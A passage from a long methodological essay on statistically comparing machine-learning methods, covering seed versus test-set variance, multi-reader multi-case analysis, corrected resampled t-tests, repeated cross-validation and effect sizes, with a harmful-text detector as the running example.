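The gap of 0.019 between A and C is about 1.1 of these standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −0.015 to 0.053. The same gap was 4.2 standard errors when the standard error included only the variation between trials.

The correlation matters a great deal, since the gap would be 0.7 standard errors at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.2 at 0.95. At 0.8, the laboratory would need about 320 messages of each kind for a gap of this size to reach the 5% threshold.

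The same figures show that a test that counts only trials can often produce false positives when the question is about new messages. Suppose A and C are equally good over all messages. On a random test set of 200 messages, their observed gap would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.018, nearly all of it due to the choice of messages. In a t-test with ten trials each, any gap above 0.0094 is significant, and the gap would exceed that threshold in about 60% of such experiments. With 40 trials each, the threshold falls to 0.0045 and the share rises to about 80%. Extra trials make this error more frequent because they reduce the measured noise but not the larger variation due to the choice of messages.

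### Trials in the place of readers

Radiologists faced this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. To compare two imaging techniques, a hospital has several radiologists read the same set of images with each technique. The readers differ in skill and the images in difficulty, but the hospital wants a conclusion that holds for other readers and patients. Researchers call this a multi-reader, multi-case study. One can apply it to detectors by treating trials as readers, messages as images and training methods as imaging techniques.

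One widely used version, LABMRMC, begins with the jackknife, leaving out one case at a time, recalculating the AUC and using the change to compute a pseudovalue for that case's contribution. It then runs an ANOVA on the pseudovalues, with cases as one of the factors. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* showed that, for AUC, these pseudovalues are directly linked to DeLong's placement values.

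Another version, by Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette, works on the AUCs themselves and makes the role of the cases easier to see. The online textbook chapter *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* gives its F statistic, which in the terms used here is

F = MS(methods) ÷ [MS(methods × trials) + J × (Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

J is the number of trials per method. MS(methods × trials) is the residual mean square from repeated-measures ANOVA. Cov₂ is the covariance that shared test cases produce between the AUCs of two trials of the same method, and Cov₃ is the corresponding covariance for two trials of different methods. A set of messages that is easy for every method raises both covariances equally, so their difference doesn't change. The difference is positive when some messages favour one method in all of its trials. If the estimated difference is negative, the formula uses zero.

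The formula without the covariance term is ordinary repeated-measures ANOVA, which the chapter presents as the analysis for fixed cases. The trials-only view and the radiologists' view therefore use the same model but differ on whether the test cases are a sample.

The formula assumes that every reader reads every case with every technique. Trials with independent seeds are not matched like this, so for the three detectors the within-group mean square, 0.0001, replaces the residual mean square. Suppose that each method's models rank the messages nearly alike, and that every pair of methods has the correlation of 0.8. Then Cov₂ is 0.0275², or 0.00076, Cov₃ is 0.00061, and the difference is 0.00015. With ten trials per method, the denominator grows from 0.0001 to 0.0016, and F falls from 9.43 to 0.58. With 40 trials per method, F would be 0.61, whereas the one-way ANOVA would give 37.7. The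 covariance term grows in proportion to the number of trials, so extra trials can no longer produce significance by themselves.

The details of such tests matter. The chapter's author simulated 2,000 experiments with equally good techniques. Obuchowski and Rockette's original test produced no significant results, when a valid test at the 5% level would have produced about 100. Stephen Hillis's new formula for the degrees of freedom brought the rate to 5%.

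Maloof tested whether ANOVA and LABMRMC lead to the same conclusions about learning algorithms. He drew artificial data from two bell-shaped distributions in nine dimensions, one for each class. Each simulation had ten training sets and one test set a quarter the size of each training set. He trained naive Bayes, nearest neighbour and a nine-neighbour method on each training set. He varied the size of the training sets and the distance between the two classes (d′, measured in standard deviations), and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination. The table shows how many simulations gave a significant difference under each method, with ANOVA first.

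| Distance between classes (d′) | 100 training cases per class | 200 per class | 300 per class | 400 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 897 / 686 | 980 / 954 | 995 / 951 | 999 / 935 |
| 1.33 | 965 / 754 | 997 / 956 | 1,000 / 958 | 999 / 935 |
| 1.66 | 981 / 780 | 998 / 950 | 999 / 944 | 999 / 941 |

ANOVA found a difference more often than LABMRMC in every setting. On the hardest task, with 100 training cases per class, the two tests disagreed in 383 simulations. The totals imply that ANOVA alone found a difference in 297 of these and LABMRMC alone in 86, so LABMRMC is not simply a stricter version of ANOVA.

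Maloof's counts cannot establish his conclusion that ANOVA is overly optimistic, because the three algorithms really did differ. He generated data with independent, bell-shaped features, which suit naive Bayes, and the other two algorithms do not exploit that structure. A significant result was therefore correct, and ANOVA's extra detections may reflect greater sensitivity. Maloof did not compare equally good algorithms, which he would have needed to do to measure false positives. He also built the ROC curves for ANOVA from decisions at a series of thresholds but gave LABMRMC numerical ratings, so part of the disagreement between the methods may come from the different scores. His argument about what a significant ANOVA generalises to does not depend on these counts.

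### This benchmark or new cases

Knopov and Shvai set out the two sources of error in a model with two levels. A trained model's true AUC, over all possible cases, is its method's average plus an effect of the seed with variance σ². The AUC measured on a test sample differs from the true one by a further error with average variance v. If every trial gets its own freshly drawn test sample, the variance of a measured AUC is

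σ² + v

and the standard error of a mean over n trials is the square root of (σ² + v) ÷ n. The ordinary spread between trials then includes the case-sampling error, and a laboratory that wants to generalise to new messages can use the standard formulas. A laboratory with plenty of labelled messages could arrange this by giving each trial a separate test set.

Most laboratories score every trial on one shared test set, T. In that case the trials estimate the difference between the methods on T, which Knopov and Shvai relate to the difference over all cases by

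Δ(T) = Δ + d_A(T) − d_C(T)

where d_A(T) and d_C(T) are the amounts by which this test set happens to favour A and C. A laboratory can estimate how large these amounts are likely to be with DeLong's method or by resampling the test cases. Neither approach helps if the benchmark as a whole is unlike the messages the detector will meet, for which one needs several benchmarks.

The opposite mistake is to count the test cases but not the trials. Knopov and Shvai simulated this with two equally good methods, a shared test set of 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative items, and seed effects with a standard deviation of 0.01. They resampled the items, kept the trained models fixed and built 95% intervals for the difference between the methods. Only about 53% of the intervals contained the true value of zero. Coverage was no better with 12 trials than with two, because the interval leaves out seed variation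 and also narrows as more trials are averaged.

A two-level bootstrap resamples both the trials and the test items. Each round draws trials with replacement within each method, draws one set of test items with replacement, scores all the chosen models on those items and records the difference between the methods' means. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded differences form the interval. In the same simulation, this interval contained the true value 84% of the time with two trials per method and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight. Two trials are too few because bootstrapping n values understates the variance of their mean by a factor of (n − 1)/n, which is one half when n is two. When the seed effects were small, the interval was wider than necessary and contained the true value in 98% to 100% of simulations. For two or three trials, Knopov and Shvai prefer an interval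 from Welch's test, which describes only the difference on the shared test set.

Researchers who evaluate language models have adopted the same tools. According to Knopov and Shvai's survey, Miller (2024) brought paired analyses to language-model benchmarks, along with clustered standard errors, which account for groups of related questions. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) dealt with the uncertainty of scores that combine several benchmarks.

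### What the spread between trials leaves out

Knopov and Shvai's data on real models show that the spread between trials can be too small to cover case-sampling error as well, though researchers sometimes hope it is large enough. They used a collection of 1,000 small image classifiers and 25 separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT, which BERT's developers had adapted to several tasks. The measure is accuracy, so a single model's case-sampling error can be calculated directly from its accuracy and the number of test cases.

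| Task | Test cases | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between trials | Case-sampling error of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 10,000 | 0.487 | 0.0136 | 0.0050 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 277 | 0.628 | 0.0609 | 0.0290 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative film review?) | 872 | 0.920 | 0.0049 | 0.0092 |
| MNLI (a larger relative of RTE) | 9,815 | 0.843 | 0.0021 | 0.0037 |

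On SST-2, accuracy varies across the 25 trials about half as much as case sampling alone would suggest. All 25 models classify the same 82% of the sentences correctly, so most of the test set contributes nothing to the spread between them. A different set of 872 sentences could still shift all 25 scores together, so the spread of 0.0049 between trials is well below the full uncertainty of one model's accuracy on new sentences. On RTE and CIFAR-10, the trials vary more than case sampling would explain.

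The spread in accuracy between trials may also have little to do with how good the models are. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan also split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

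To explain this, Jordan compared each run to a series of biased coin flips, one per test image, with the chance of an error equal to that image's error rate over all runs. If the flips were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Only the small excess can come from some models being better overall than others. Jordan proves that the excess variance, multiplied by n ÷ (n − 1) for n test images, is an unbiased estimate of how much the models' accuracy varies over all possible images. This gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the one observed on the test set.

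For a task with two classes, if the models' errors behave in this way and their votes are well calibrated (when 70% of the models call a message harmful, about 70% of such messages are), the variance in accuracy between runs is roughly the error rate divided by twice the number of test cases. A detector that misclassifies 10% of 200 test messages would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points across seeds, even if all its trained versions were equally good on new messages. Jordan's rule does not carry over directly to AUC, but it suggests that a laboratory that picks the best of ten runs may gain nothing on new messages.

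Trials are still useful, because averaging over them removes the run-to-run noise from each method's score on the test set. Seeds also do produce better and worse models in some cases. When Jordan adapted BERT-Large to a sentence-comparison task 1,000 times, the standard deviation across runs was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 over all possible cases. For the smaller BERT-Base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Real differences also appeared when the test images were unlike the training images. Models trained on ImageNet photographs varied by an estimated 0.034 points on new photographs of the same kind and by 0.257 points on sketches. A detector of harmful text will often receive messages unlike its training data, and the choice of seed may matter more on those messages than an ordinary test set suggests.

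Shared test cases can also distort an ANOVA that uses the cases as its observations. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged a model that names pictures and compared its mistakes with those of 278 people who had lost some of their language after a stroke. They used 50 seeds to choose which parts of the model to damage. To test whether the seed mattered, they ran a one-way ANOVA across the seeds, with the 278 patients as the observations for each seed. They obtained F(49, 13850) = 0.285 (p > 0.999) and interpreted this as evidence of excellent stability.

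An F that far below 1 is suspicious, because independent observations would almost never produce it with these degrees of freedom. The probable cause is that every seed used the same patients. Some patients are easy to match whatever the seed, so differences between patients inflate the variance within each seed but don't affect the differences between the seeds' averages. If the seeds had no effect, patient differences would have to account for about 70% of the variance to produce an F of 0.285. A test with that much irrelevant variance in its denominator could easily miss a real effect of the seed. A repeated-measures ANOVA with the patients as matched units would remove that variance. Yang and colleagues' counts are better evidence of stability. On average, a single seed gave a close match for 252.8 of the 278 patients, with a standard deviation of only 2.6 between seeds.

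### How much the cases matter to a difference

The strength of the argument depends on how much a test set favours one method over another, and there is evidence that it can be very little. Maloof, Beiden and Wagner (2002), in *Analysis of Competing Classifiers using Components of Variance of ROC Accuracy Measures*, measured the sources of variance using almost the same design as Maloof's simulations, with ten training sets and one test set. They compared pairs of algorithms in 300 simulations per setting and used bootstrap experiments to separate the effects of training sets, test cases and their combinations.

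For a single classifier, the test cases contributed the most variance. In the comparison of naive Bayes with a quadratic discriminant, on the easier task with 100 training cases per class, they added 0.0029 to the variance of one AUC, and the training sets added 0.0017. For the difference between the two classifiers, the training sets contributed more, because most of the effect of the test cases was common to both classifiers and cancelled, whereas a given training set often suited one algorithm better than the other. Maloof and colleagues conclude that training sets dominate the variance when comparing two classifiers, except with small samples and weakly separated classes.

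Their model gives the variance of a difference between two mean AUCs, each over J training sets, as

2 × (σ²ₐₜ ÷ J + σ²ₐ꜀ + σ²ₐₜ꜀ ÷ J)

σ²ₐₜ measures how much the algorithms' relative performance varies with the training set, σ²ₐ꜀ how much it varies with the test case, and σ²ₐₜ꜀ how much it depends on the particular combination of the two. Only σ²ₐ꜀ does not shrink as J grows, and it is the same quantity as Cov₂ − Cov₃ in the radiologists' formula. It was close to zero in these simulations, so an ANOVA that ignores the test cases would lose little. This also makes it more plausible that ANOVA's extra detections in Maloof's own experiment were mostly correct.

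The result comes from artificial data with bell-shaped classes, where the same cases may be hard for all the algorithms. Detectors of harmful text that rely on different cues, such as single words and whole sentences, could disagree much more. With a correlation of 0.8, the gap of 0.019 between A and C is unconvincing. If the correlation were 0.99, the case-sampling error of the difference would fall to 0.0039, and the gap would be 3.2 standard errors even with the variation between trials included. The laboratory can estimate the correlation from scores it already has instead of assuming a value.

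The result doesn't support seed-only trials either, since those keep the training set fixed and so miss the source of variance that Maloof and colleagues found to be largest. Yousef (2019), in *Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers*, argues for counting both the training and test samples. He traces the common belief that the test sample is the larger source of variance to an analysis of classifiers close to the theoretical optimum, where a limited training set has almost no effect. Few real classifiers are that close. He gives the example of a model that predicted survival in lymphoma patients. Its developers trained it on 95 biopsies and confirmed it on 96 others with a p-value below 0.001, but when the statistician Robert Tibshirani swapped the two sets and applied the same recipe, it did not produce the same model.

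## The case for varying the training data, and the dependence it creates

Running more seeds on the original 95 biopsies would not have revealed that the lymphoma recipe produces a different model when trained on other patients. Anyone who recommends a method to people with their own data therefore has reason to vary the training data as well as the seed. Most researchers do this by repeatedly splitting one dataset.

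Trials that vary only the random seed are independent, but their results apply to only one training set. Resampling the training data covers many training sets. Because these sets come from the same collection and share examples, however, the scores are correlated and the usual standard error is too small.

Researchers with plenty of data can avoid the problem. Dietterich describes how the DELVE project, an early effort to standardise comparisons of learning methods, divided a large data set into one test set and several training sets that shared no examples. The project trained each algorithm on every training set and used an analysis of variance with terms for the algorithm, the training set and the individual test example. Data are rarely that plentiful. Eve and colleagues looked at the most used fifth of the data sets on OpenML, a public repository, and found that more than half had fewer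 than 1,000 examples.

### How much the training data matter

In 2021, Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues compared how much data order, starting weights, tuning and the way researchers split the data contribute to variation in machine-learning benchmarks. According to Eve and colleagues' summary, data splitting contributed the most.

A new split changes both the training examples and the test cases, so this ranking does not show which of the two is responsible. Much like Knopov and Shvai, Eve and colleagues distinguish noise due to a finite test set from real differences between trained models, but here those differences come from the training data as well as the seed. The training-set effect that Maloof and colleagues measured in 2002 is one of these real differences.

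Real differences between models can be large when training sets differ in what they cover. In their work on molecules, Martínez Crespo and colleagues also arranged the cross-validation so that each molecule was predicted by some models that had trained on its kinds of atom and some that had not. With about 800 or more training molecules, the error on the same molecule was 11% to 37% higher when its kinds of atom were missing from training. They left these atoms out deliberately, so random resampling would usually have a smaller effect.

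### Why shared examples make the standard error too small

Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 labelled messages. It draws 10 random splits, each with 800 messages for training and 200 for testing, and trains B and C on every split. Any two training sets share about 640 messages, and any two test sets share about 40.

Let Dⱼ be C's AUC minus B's on split j. It has three parts:

Dⱼ = Δ + u + eⱼ

Δ is the true average difference, u is the chance effect of this particular collection of 1,000 messages, which may suit one method, and eⱼ is the chance effect of split j. The laboratory wants to know Δ, but u shifts all ten differences by the same amount, so averaging more splits does not remove u, and u does not widen the spread between them.

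Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out the consequences. If each difference has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the mean of J differences has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

while the sample variance S² is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). The ordinary formula for the squared standard error, S²/J, therefore makes two mistakes. It starts from a variance that is too small, and it leaves out the part that does not shrink as J grows. The true variance is larger than the formula's by a factor of 1 + Jρ/(1 − ρ).

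With a correlation of 0.2 and 10 splits, this factor is 3.5, so the true standard error is 1.87 times the calculated one. If the two methods were equally good and the differences followed bell curves, an ordinary paired t-test at the 5% level would give the following false positives.

| Number of splits | True standard error ÷ calculated one | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 26% |
| 30 | 2.9 | 49% |
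| 100 | 5.1 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 90% |

More splits make the estimate of Δ more accurate only up to a point, but the calculated standard error keeps falling towards zero, as it does with extra trials on a shared test set.

The scores alone are not enough, in general, to estimate ρ and correct for it. Nadeau and Bengio proved that, for repeated random splits, no method using only the test results can give an unbiased estimate of the variance of the mean for every kind of data. Bengio and Yves Grandvalet reached the same conclusion for k-fold cross-validation in 2004. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that there are three unknowns, the true mean, variance and correlation, but the scores provide only a sample mean and a sample variance. A small sample variance could mean that the scores vary little or that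 they are highly correlated. Approximations can still work well in many cases, and experiments can be designed to collect other information.

### Dietterich's five tests

Dietterich measured how often five such tests give false positives by applying them to algorithms with equal average performance, so that every significant result was an error.

| Test | What it compares | False positives | Power |
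|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled t-test | Paired scores from several random splits | Very many | Not pursued |
| Cross-validated t-test | Paired scores from the folds of 10-fold cross-validation | Consistently too many | Highest |
| Difference of two proportions | The two error rates on one test set | Too many in some situations | Low |
| McNemar's test | The cases that only one of the two models gets wrong | Acceptable | Reasonable |
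| 5×2 cv test | Paired scores from five random halvings of the data | Acceptable | Slightly above McNemar's |

A laboratory that drew ten random splits and treated the ten differences as independent would be using the resampled t-test. This test did so badly in his first simulations that he left it out of the later experiments with real learning algorithms.

McNemar's test avoids the dependence by training each method only once. If b test cases are wrong only for the first model and c only for the second, the test calculates

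(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

and finds a significant difference when the result exceeds 3.84. Dietterich warns that the test does not measure variation from the training data or the seed, so it suits only cases where one believes that variation to be small. It also works on right and wrong answers, so a laboratory that compares AUCs would first have to choose a threshold for each detector.

The 5×2 cv test was Dietterich's own proposal. The laboratory divides its data into two random halves, trains both methods on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. It does this five times. The two training sets in each division have no messages in common. The test divides the very first difference by a standard error based on the variances within the five pairs:

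t = d₁ ÷ √[(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²) ÷ 5]

The threshold is 2.57 for 5 degrees of freedom. Using only one difference in the numerator keeps false positives down, but Zeng and colleagues point out that it discards the other nine differences' information about the size of the gap and greatly reduces the test's power. Dietterich recommended this test for algorithms that are practical to run ten times, and McNemar's test for those that can be run only once.

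### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio took another route. They kept the resampled t-test and replaced the unknown correlation with a guess. If the training set hardly affects the result on any given test case, two splits are correlated only because they share test cases. In the laboratory's splits, two test sets of 200 share about 40 messages, which gives a correlation of 40 ÷ 200, or 0.2. In general the guess is the share of the data used for testing. Substituting it into the formula for the variance gives

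t = D̄ ÷ √[(1/J + n₂/n₁) × S²]

where D̄ is the mean difference, n₁ the number of training examples and n₂ the number of test examples. The only change from an ordinary paired t-test is the added n₂/n₁, and the threshold still comes from the t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose C beats B by 0.013 on average over the 10 splits, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.010. The ratio n₂/n₁ is 200 ÷ 800, or 0.25, so the corrected standard error is 0.010 × √(0.1 + 0.25) = 0.0059.

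| | Standard error | t | p-value | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test | 0.0032 | 4.11 | 0.003 | 0.0058 to 0.0202 |
| Corrected t-test | 0.0059 | 2.20 | 0.056 | −0.0004 to 0.0264 |

The threshold for 9 degrees of freedom is 2.26, so the corrected result falls just short of significance, though most of the interval lies above zero. The strong evidence in the first row came largely from counting the same 1,000 messages ten times.

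With two more splits, 12 in all, and the same mean and standard deviation, the corrected t would be 2.25, above the threshold of 2.20, so the difference would be significant. Adding more splits could never raise the corrected t above 2.6, whereas the ordinary t would grow without limit.

Nadeau and Bengio call their guess a "very naive surrogate" for the correlation. They expect it to work for methods whose models change little from one training set to another, such as simple models trained on plenty of data. They are less confident about decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, whose models can change a lot. The guess can be too high or too low, so the corrected test can be too cautious or too lenient.

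Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a more cautious alternative. The laboratory splits its data into two halves and runs the whole comparison within each. This gives two independent results, from which one can estimate the variance without guessing a correlation. The estimate is for smaller training sets than the laboratory really uses. They conjecture that results usually vary more with less training data, which would make the estimate err on the high side.

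### The case for 25 cross-validation scores

Ash, Wognum and colleagues (2025), in *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning*, take a more permissive view and recommend varying the seed and the data together. They wrote their guidelines for chemists who predict the properties of possible drugs, a field in which most benchmark studies report only average scores. Their first argument is that a comparison on a single split resembles a laboratory experiment without replicates. If many researchers test many methods on the same split, some methods will look better by chance, and another split might reverse the result.

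Researchers then have to choose a number of folds. Using many folds makes the training sets nearly identical and the scores strongly dependent, while using few gives too few scores for a sensitive test. Dietterich's 5×2 design dealt with the overlap between training sets, but he developed it on data sets of 300 examples. Ash and colleagues find that it is underpowered for modern data sets and that it estimates performance poorly because each model trains on only half the data.

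For collections of 500 to 100,000 molecules, Ash and colleagues compromise on 5 × 5 cross-validation, which is five rounds of 5-fold cross-validation with a new division of the data each round. Every method trains on the same 25 training sets. They enter each method's 25 scores into a repeated-measures ANOVA without first averaging the folds, then apply Tukey's HSD. They describe the scores as "sufficiently independent" and treat 25 as the minimum number for their tests.

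The protocol has the advantages of comparing all methods on the same splits, limiting false positives from multiple comparisons, and giving a confidence interval for every difference. Researchers can also run it with ordinary software, which matters because many papers in the field include no statistical test. Ash and colleagues tell readers to check the assumptions and to explain why a significant difference would matter in practice.

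The claim of sufficient independence rests on their experiment comparing several procedures with a slower, nested form of cross-validation that estimates uncertainty more accurately. They report that 5 × 5 cross-validation came reasonably close to the nested form, and that its variance estimate was more stable and accurate than those of the 5 × 2 and McNemar procedures. This supports using 5 × 5 cross-validation to measure performance, but it supports the test less strongly, because a good estimate of how much scores vary does not show that dividing that variance by 25 is valid.

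Nadeau and Bengio's formula increases the standard error to account for dependence between the scores. With 25 scores of standard deviation S and a test set a quarter the size of the training set, the ordinary standard error is S × √(1/25), or 0.20 × S. The corrected one is S × √(1/25 + 1/4), or 0.54 × S, which is 2.7 times larger. If B and C had the same mean difference and standard deviation in this design, their gap would fall from 6.5 standard errors to 2.4.

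That factor is approximate, because Nadeau and Bengio derived it for random splits, in which test sets overlap by chance. In one round of 5-fold cross-validation, the test sets do not overlap. If shared test cases were the only source of correlation, the five scores from one round would be independent of each other and correlated only with scores from other rounds. The standard error for 5 × 5 cross-validation would then be about 2.4 times the ordinary one instead of 2.7. Shared training examples, which this calculation ignores, can increase the correlation. The true factor depends on the method and the data, but it would be 1 only if neither shared test cases nor shared training examples had an effect.

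The preprint *Practically significant method comparison protocols for machine learning* (2024) advises against repeated random splits because they create dependence. In a December 2024 comment, Jackson Burns questioned this advice because repeated cross-validation is very similar. The overlap between test sets supports his objection. Two random test sets that each contain a fifth of the data share about a fifth of their cases, and so do two folds from different rounds of five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation has less overlap only within a round, where the folds share no cases.

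The correction matters most for small differences. Ash and colleagues compare neural networks with LightGBM, a decision-tree method, at finding soluble molecules among 2,173 compounds. One network finds 0.17 more of the soluble compounds, as a share of the total soluble, than LightGBM does, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.19. Making that interval 2.7 times wider would give about 0.12 to 0.22, which still excludes zero. If the gain were 0.03 and the original interval equally narrow, the widened interval would include zero.

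### What averaging the folds achieves

Martínez Crespo and colleagues used the same 5 × 5 design and averaged the five folds of each repeat. They also checked whether the folds were correlated, using the intraclass correlation, which is high when scores from the same repeat resemble each other more than they resemble scores from other repeats. It averaged between −0.05 and 0.04 for the five main networks. They concluded that the folds contribute essentially independent information, with each network's 25 scores equivalent to 20 to 23 independent ones.

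This check cannot detect the dependence that causes most of the problems. All 25 training sets come from the same collection of molecules, so if that collection happens to suit one network, that network scores higher in every repeat. The intraclass correlation only compares repeats with each other, so it can be zero even when all 25 scores contain the same error.

Averaging has the same limitation. If the folds of a repeat are no more alike than folds from different repeats, each average has a variance of S²/5, and the mean of five averages has a standard error of √(S²/25), the same as before. But the degrees of freedom for a single network's interval fall from 24 to 4, which raises the multiplier from 2.06 to 2.78 and makes the interval about 35% wider. This gives some protection, but much less than a factor of 2.7 would.

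Averaging can make matters worse if a researcher then applies the corrected t-test to the averages. Zeng and colleagues found that this combination gives many false positives because it assumes too little correlation between repeats.

The main result of Martínez Crespo and colleagues does not depend on these details. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true values, their chosen network scored 0.888 and the best network with built-in rotational symmetry scored 0.798, each with an interval of ±0.006. The intervals would still be far apart if they were three times as wide. The larger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the ranking may not apply to kinds of atom outside their one held-out set.

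### How often the error occurs, and what it costs

Almost three decades after Dietterich's warning, most researchers still ignore the dependence. In leading biomedical journals, Zeng and colleagues found 1,875 studies that used cross-validation to compare models. More than half did not clearly report any test or confidence interval. Of the 210 that described a test on cross-validation results well enough to assess, 204 (97%) used one that assumes independent folds. The proportion was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared their code.

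To measure the consequences, they took a sample from one of four real data sets and made two copies. They scrambled the labels of the same share of examples in each copy, choosing the examples independently, and trained the same algorithm on both. Neither model had an advantage on average, so a valid test should have found a difference at most 5% of the time. Across 420 scenarios, the ordinary paired t-test found one about 19% of the time after one round of 10-fold cross-validation and 77% of the time after 30 rounds. The rates expected from Nadeau and Bengio's guess about the correlation were 15% and 74%, so the guess was close on average but slightly low.

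DeLong's test did no better when Zeng and colleagues applied it to predictions from cross-validation. On one data set, its false-positive rate was 21% with one round of cross-validation and 77% with 30. The test assumes fixed models, but in cross-validation each fold has its own model, and every test case also helps train the models for the other folds.

The corrected t-test was much better but not fully reliable. Its false-positive rate was clearly above 5% in 19% of the scenarios with 5-fold cross-validation and in 44% with 10-fold. When Zeng and colleagues created the equally good models in a different way, the problem disappeared. The correction is a fixed guess, and whether it is large enough therefore depends on the data and on how the two models differ.

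Their own proposal, SHARP, makes up for the missing information by changing the design, as Nadeau and Bengio's cautious method did. In each repeat, the laboratory randomly divides its data into two halves, runs cross-validation separately within each half, and averages the differences between the two methods. The two averages come from separate examples, so they are independent, and half of their squared difference is, on average, the true variance of one of them. The laboratory can then use the spread across repeats to estimate the correlation instead of assuming it.

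SHARP kept false positives near 5% in almost all scenarios and, with 5-fold cross-validation, detected real differences 27.8 percentage points more often than the 5×2 test. However, every model trains on less than half the data, so if C needs many messages to outperform B, SHARP may miss an advantage that C would have with the full collection. For small data sets, Zeng and colleagues consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative.

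They also warn against dismissing the 204 studies. An invalid test makes the stated uncertainty too small but does not bias the estimated difference, and large differences would remain significant after a correction.

### Whether to repeat the splits

Eve and colleagues argue for splitting the data many times, because more splits make the estimate more precise, even though ordinary tests become less reliable with every repeat. They measure the benefit as the factor by which the test set would have to grow for a single split to be equally precise. With a fifth of the data used for testing, Nadeau and Bengio's guess implies a factor of 4.2 after 20 splits and never more than 5. On real data, Eve and colleagues found factors of up to about 11 after 20 splits. In simulations with 200 splits, the factor was about 5 for ridge regression, a simple linear method, and 15 for a more flexible one.

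A factor of 11 would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.04 between splits, far below the 0.2 assumed in the corrected t-test. One cannot simply put 0.04 into the formula, because Eve and colleagues measured how far each test score lay from the trained model's true performance, which removes the variation caused by the training data. They also studied the score of one algorithm, and the correlation for a difference between two algorithms' scores may not be the same. Their result still shows that the guess of 0.2 can be too high, just as Zeng and colleagues showed that it can be too low.

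An earlier paper, *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, concludes from experiments that repetition is not useful for the questions that matter most in practice. The disagreement is partly about what to estimate. Repeating the splits averages out the effect of chance in any one split, which helps when one wants a stable average for a method. It cannot remove the effect of chance in which data were collected, and that may be most of the uncertainty about how a method will do on new data. Eve and colleagues suggest deciding case by case, using a statistic that predicts from the first few splits whether more would help.

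The number of splits should not decide the outcome of a model comparison, but Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models* that it easily can. They trained a simple classifier on brain scans and made two versions of it, adding random numbers to the coefficients in one and subtracting the same numbers in the other, so that neither had a built-in advantage. They compared the two versions using cross-validation with 2 to 50 folds and 1 to 10 repeats, and ran each combination of folds and repeats 100 times.

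The versions appeared to differ more often as the number of folds and repeats increased. When the task was to identify sex from scans of children, going from 1 repeat to 10 raised the share of significant results from the ordinary t-test by an average of 49 percentage points, and going from 2 folds to 50 raised it by 7. The corrected t-test was more conservative, but its results still depended on the number of folds and repeats.

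Some of these significant results may be true. Each comparison used one set of random numbers throughout, so one version may really have been slightly better on the population, and a more precise test would detect that difference more often. This could explain some of the corrected test's behaviour, since that test is supposed to gain some power from more repeats. It is a less plausible explanation for a 49-point increase from ten repeats of the same data.

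Jafrasteh and colleagues then compared five ordinary classifiers using four tests and 25 combinations of folds and repeats. On the scans of children, every pair of classifiers differed significantly in at least one of the 100 analyses, but no pair did in all of them. A researcher who tries several designs and reports the most favourable could therefore claim a significant difference between almost any two of these classifiers. Fixing the number of splits and the test in advance prevents this. So does deciding beforehand how large a gain in accuracy would be worth having, which Jafrasteh and colleagues also suggest.

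## The case for judging the size of a difference instead of its p-value

Critics of significance tests consider it the wrong question to ask whether two methods differ at all. Two different methods almost never have exactly the same true mean, so enough trials will make almost any difference significant. A laboratory can instead decide in advance how large a gain would be worth having, then ask whether the difference is at least that large.

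For two methods with n trials each and the same standard deviation s, the t statistic is

t = (difference ÷ s) × √(n ÷ 2)

The gap of 0.006 between A and B gives a t of 1.34 with 10 trials each. If the laboratory ran 100 trials of each and found the same means and standard deviations, t would be 4.24 and the p-value would fall from 0.20 to about 0.00003. With 10,000 trials each, even a gap of 0.0003 would be statistically significant. The difference may be real on these test messages, but it would be too small to justify replacing a working detector.

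A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and how precisely it was measured. With 10 trials each, the gap of 0.019 between A and C has a t of 4.25, almost the same as the gap of 0.006 between A and B with 100 trials each. The larger gap's p-value is 0.0005, more than ten times that of the smaller gap, because ten trials give a less reliable estimate of the standard deviation. Ranking the gaps by p-value would therefore wrongly place the smaller one first.

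The May 2026 chemistry paper *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* compared models over 199 repeats of cross-validation. The team expected even small differences to be statistically significant with so many repeats, so they focused on effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is. They also drew smaller samples from the 199 repeats and plotted p-values and effect sizes against the number of repeats to see how much each depended on it.

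Their effect size was the rank-biserial correlation. One ranks the differences between two models from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the repeats that each model won:

r = (ranks won by the first − ranks won by the second) ÷ (sum of all ranks)

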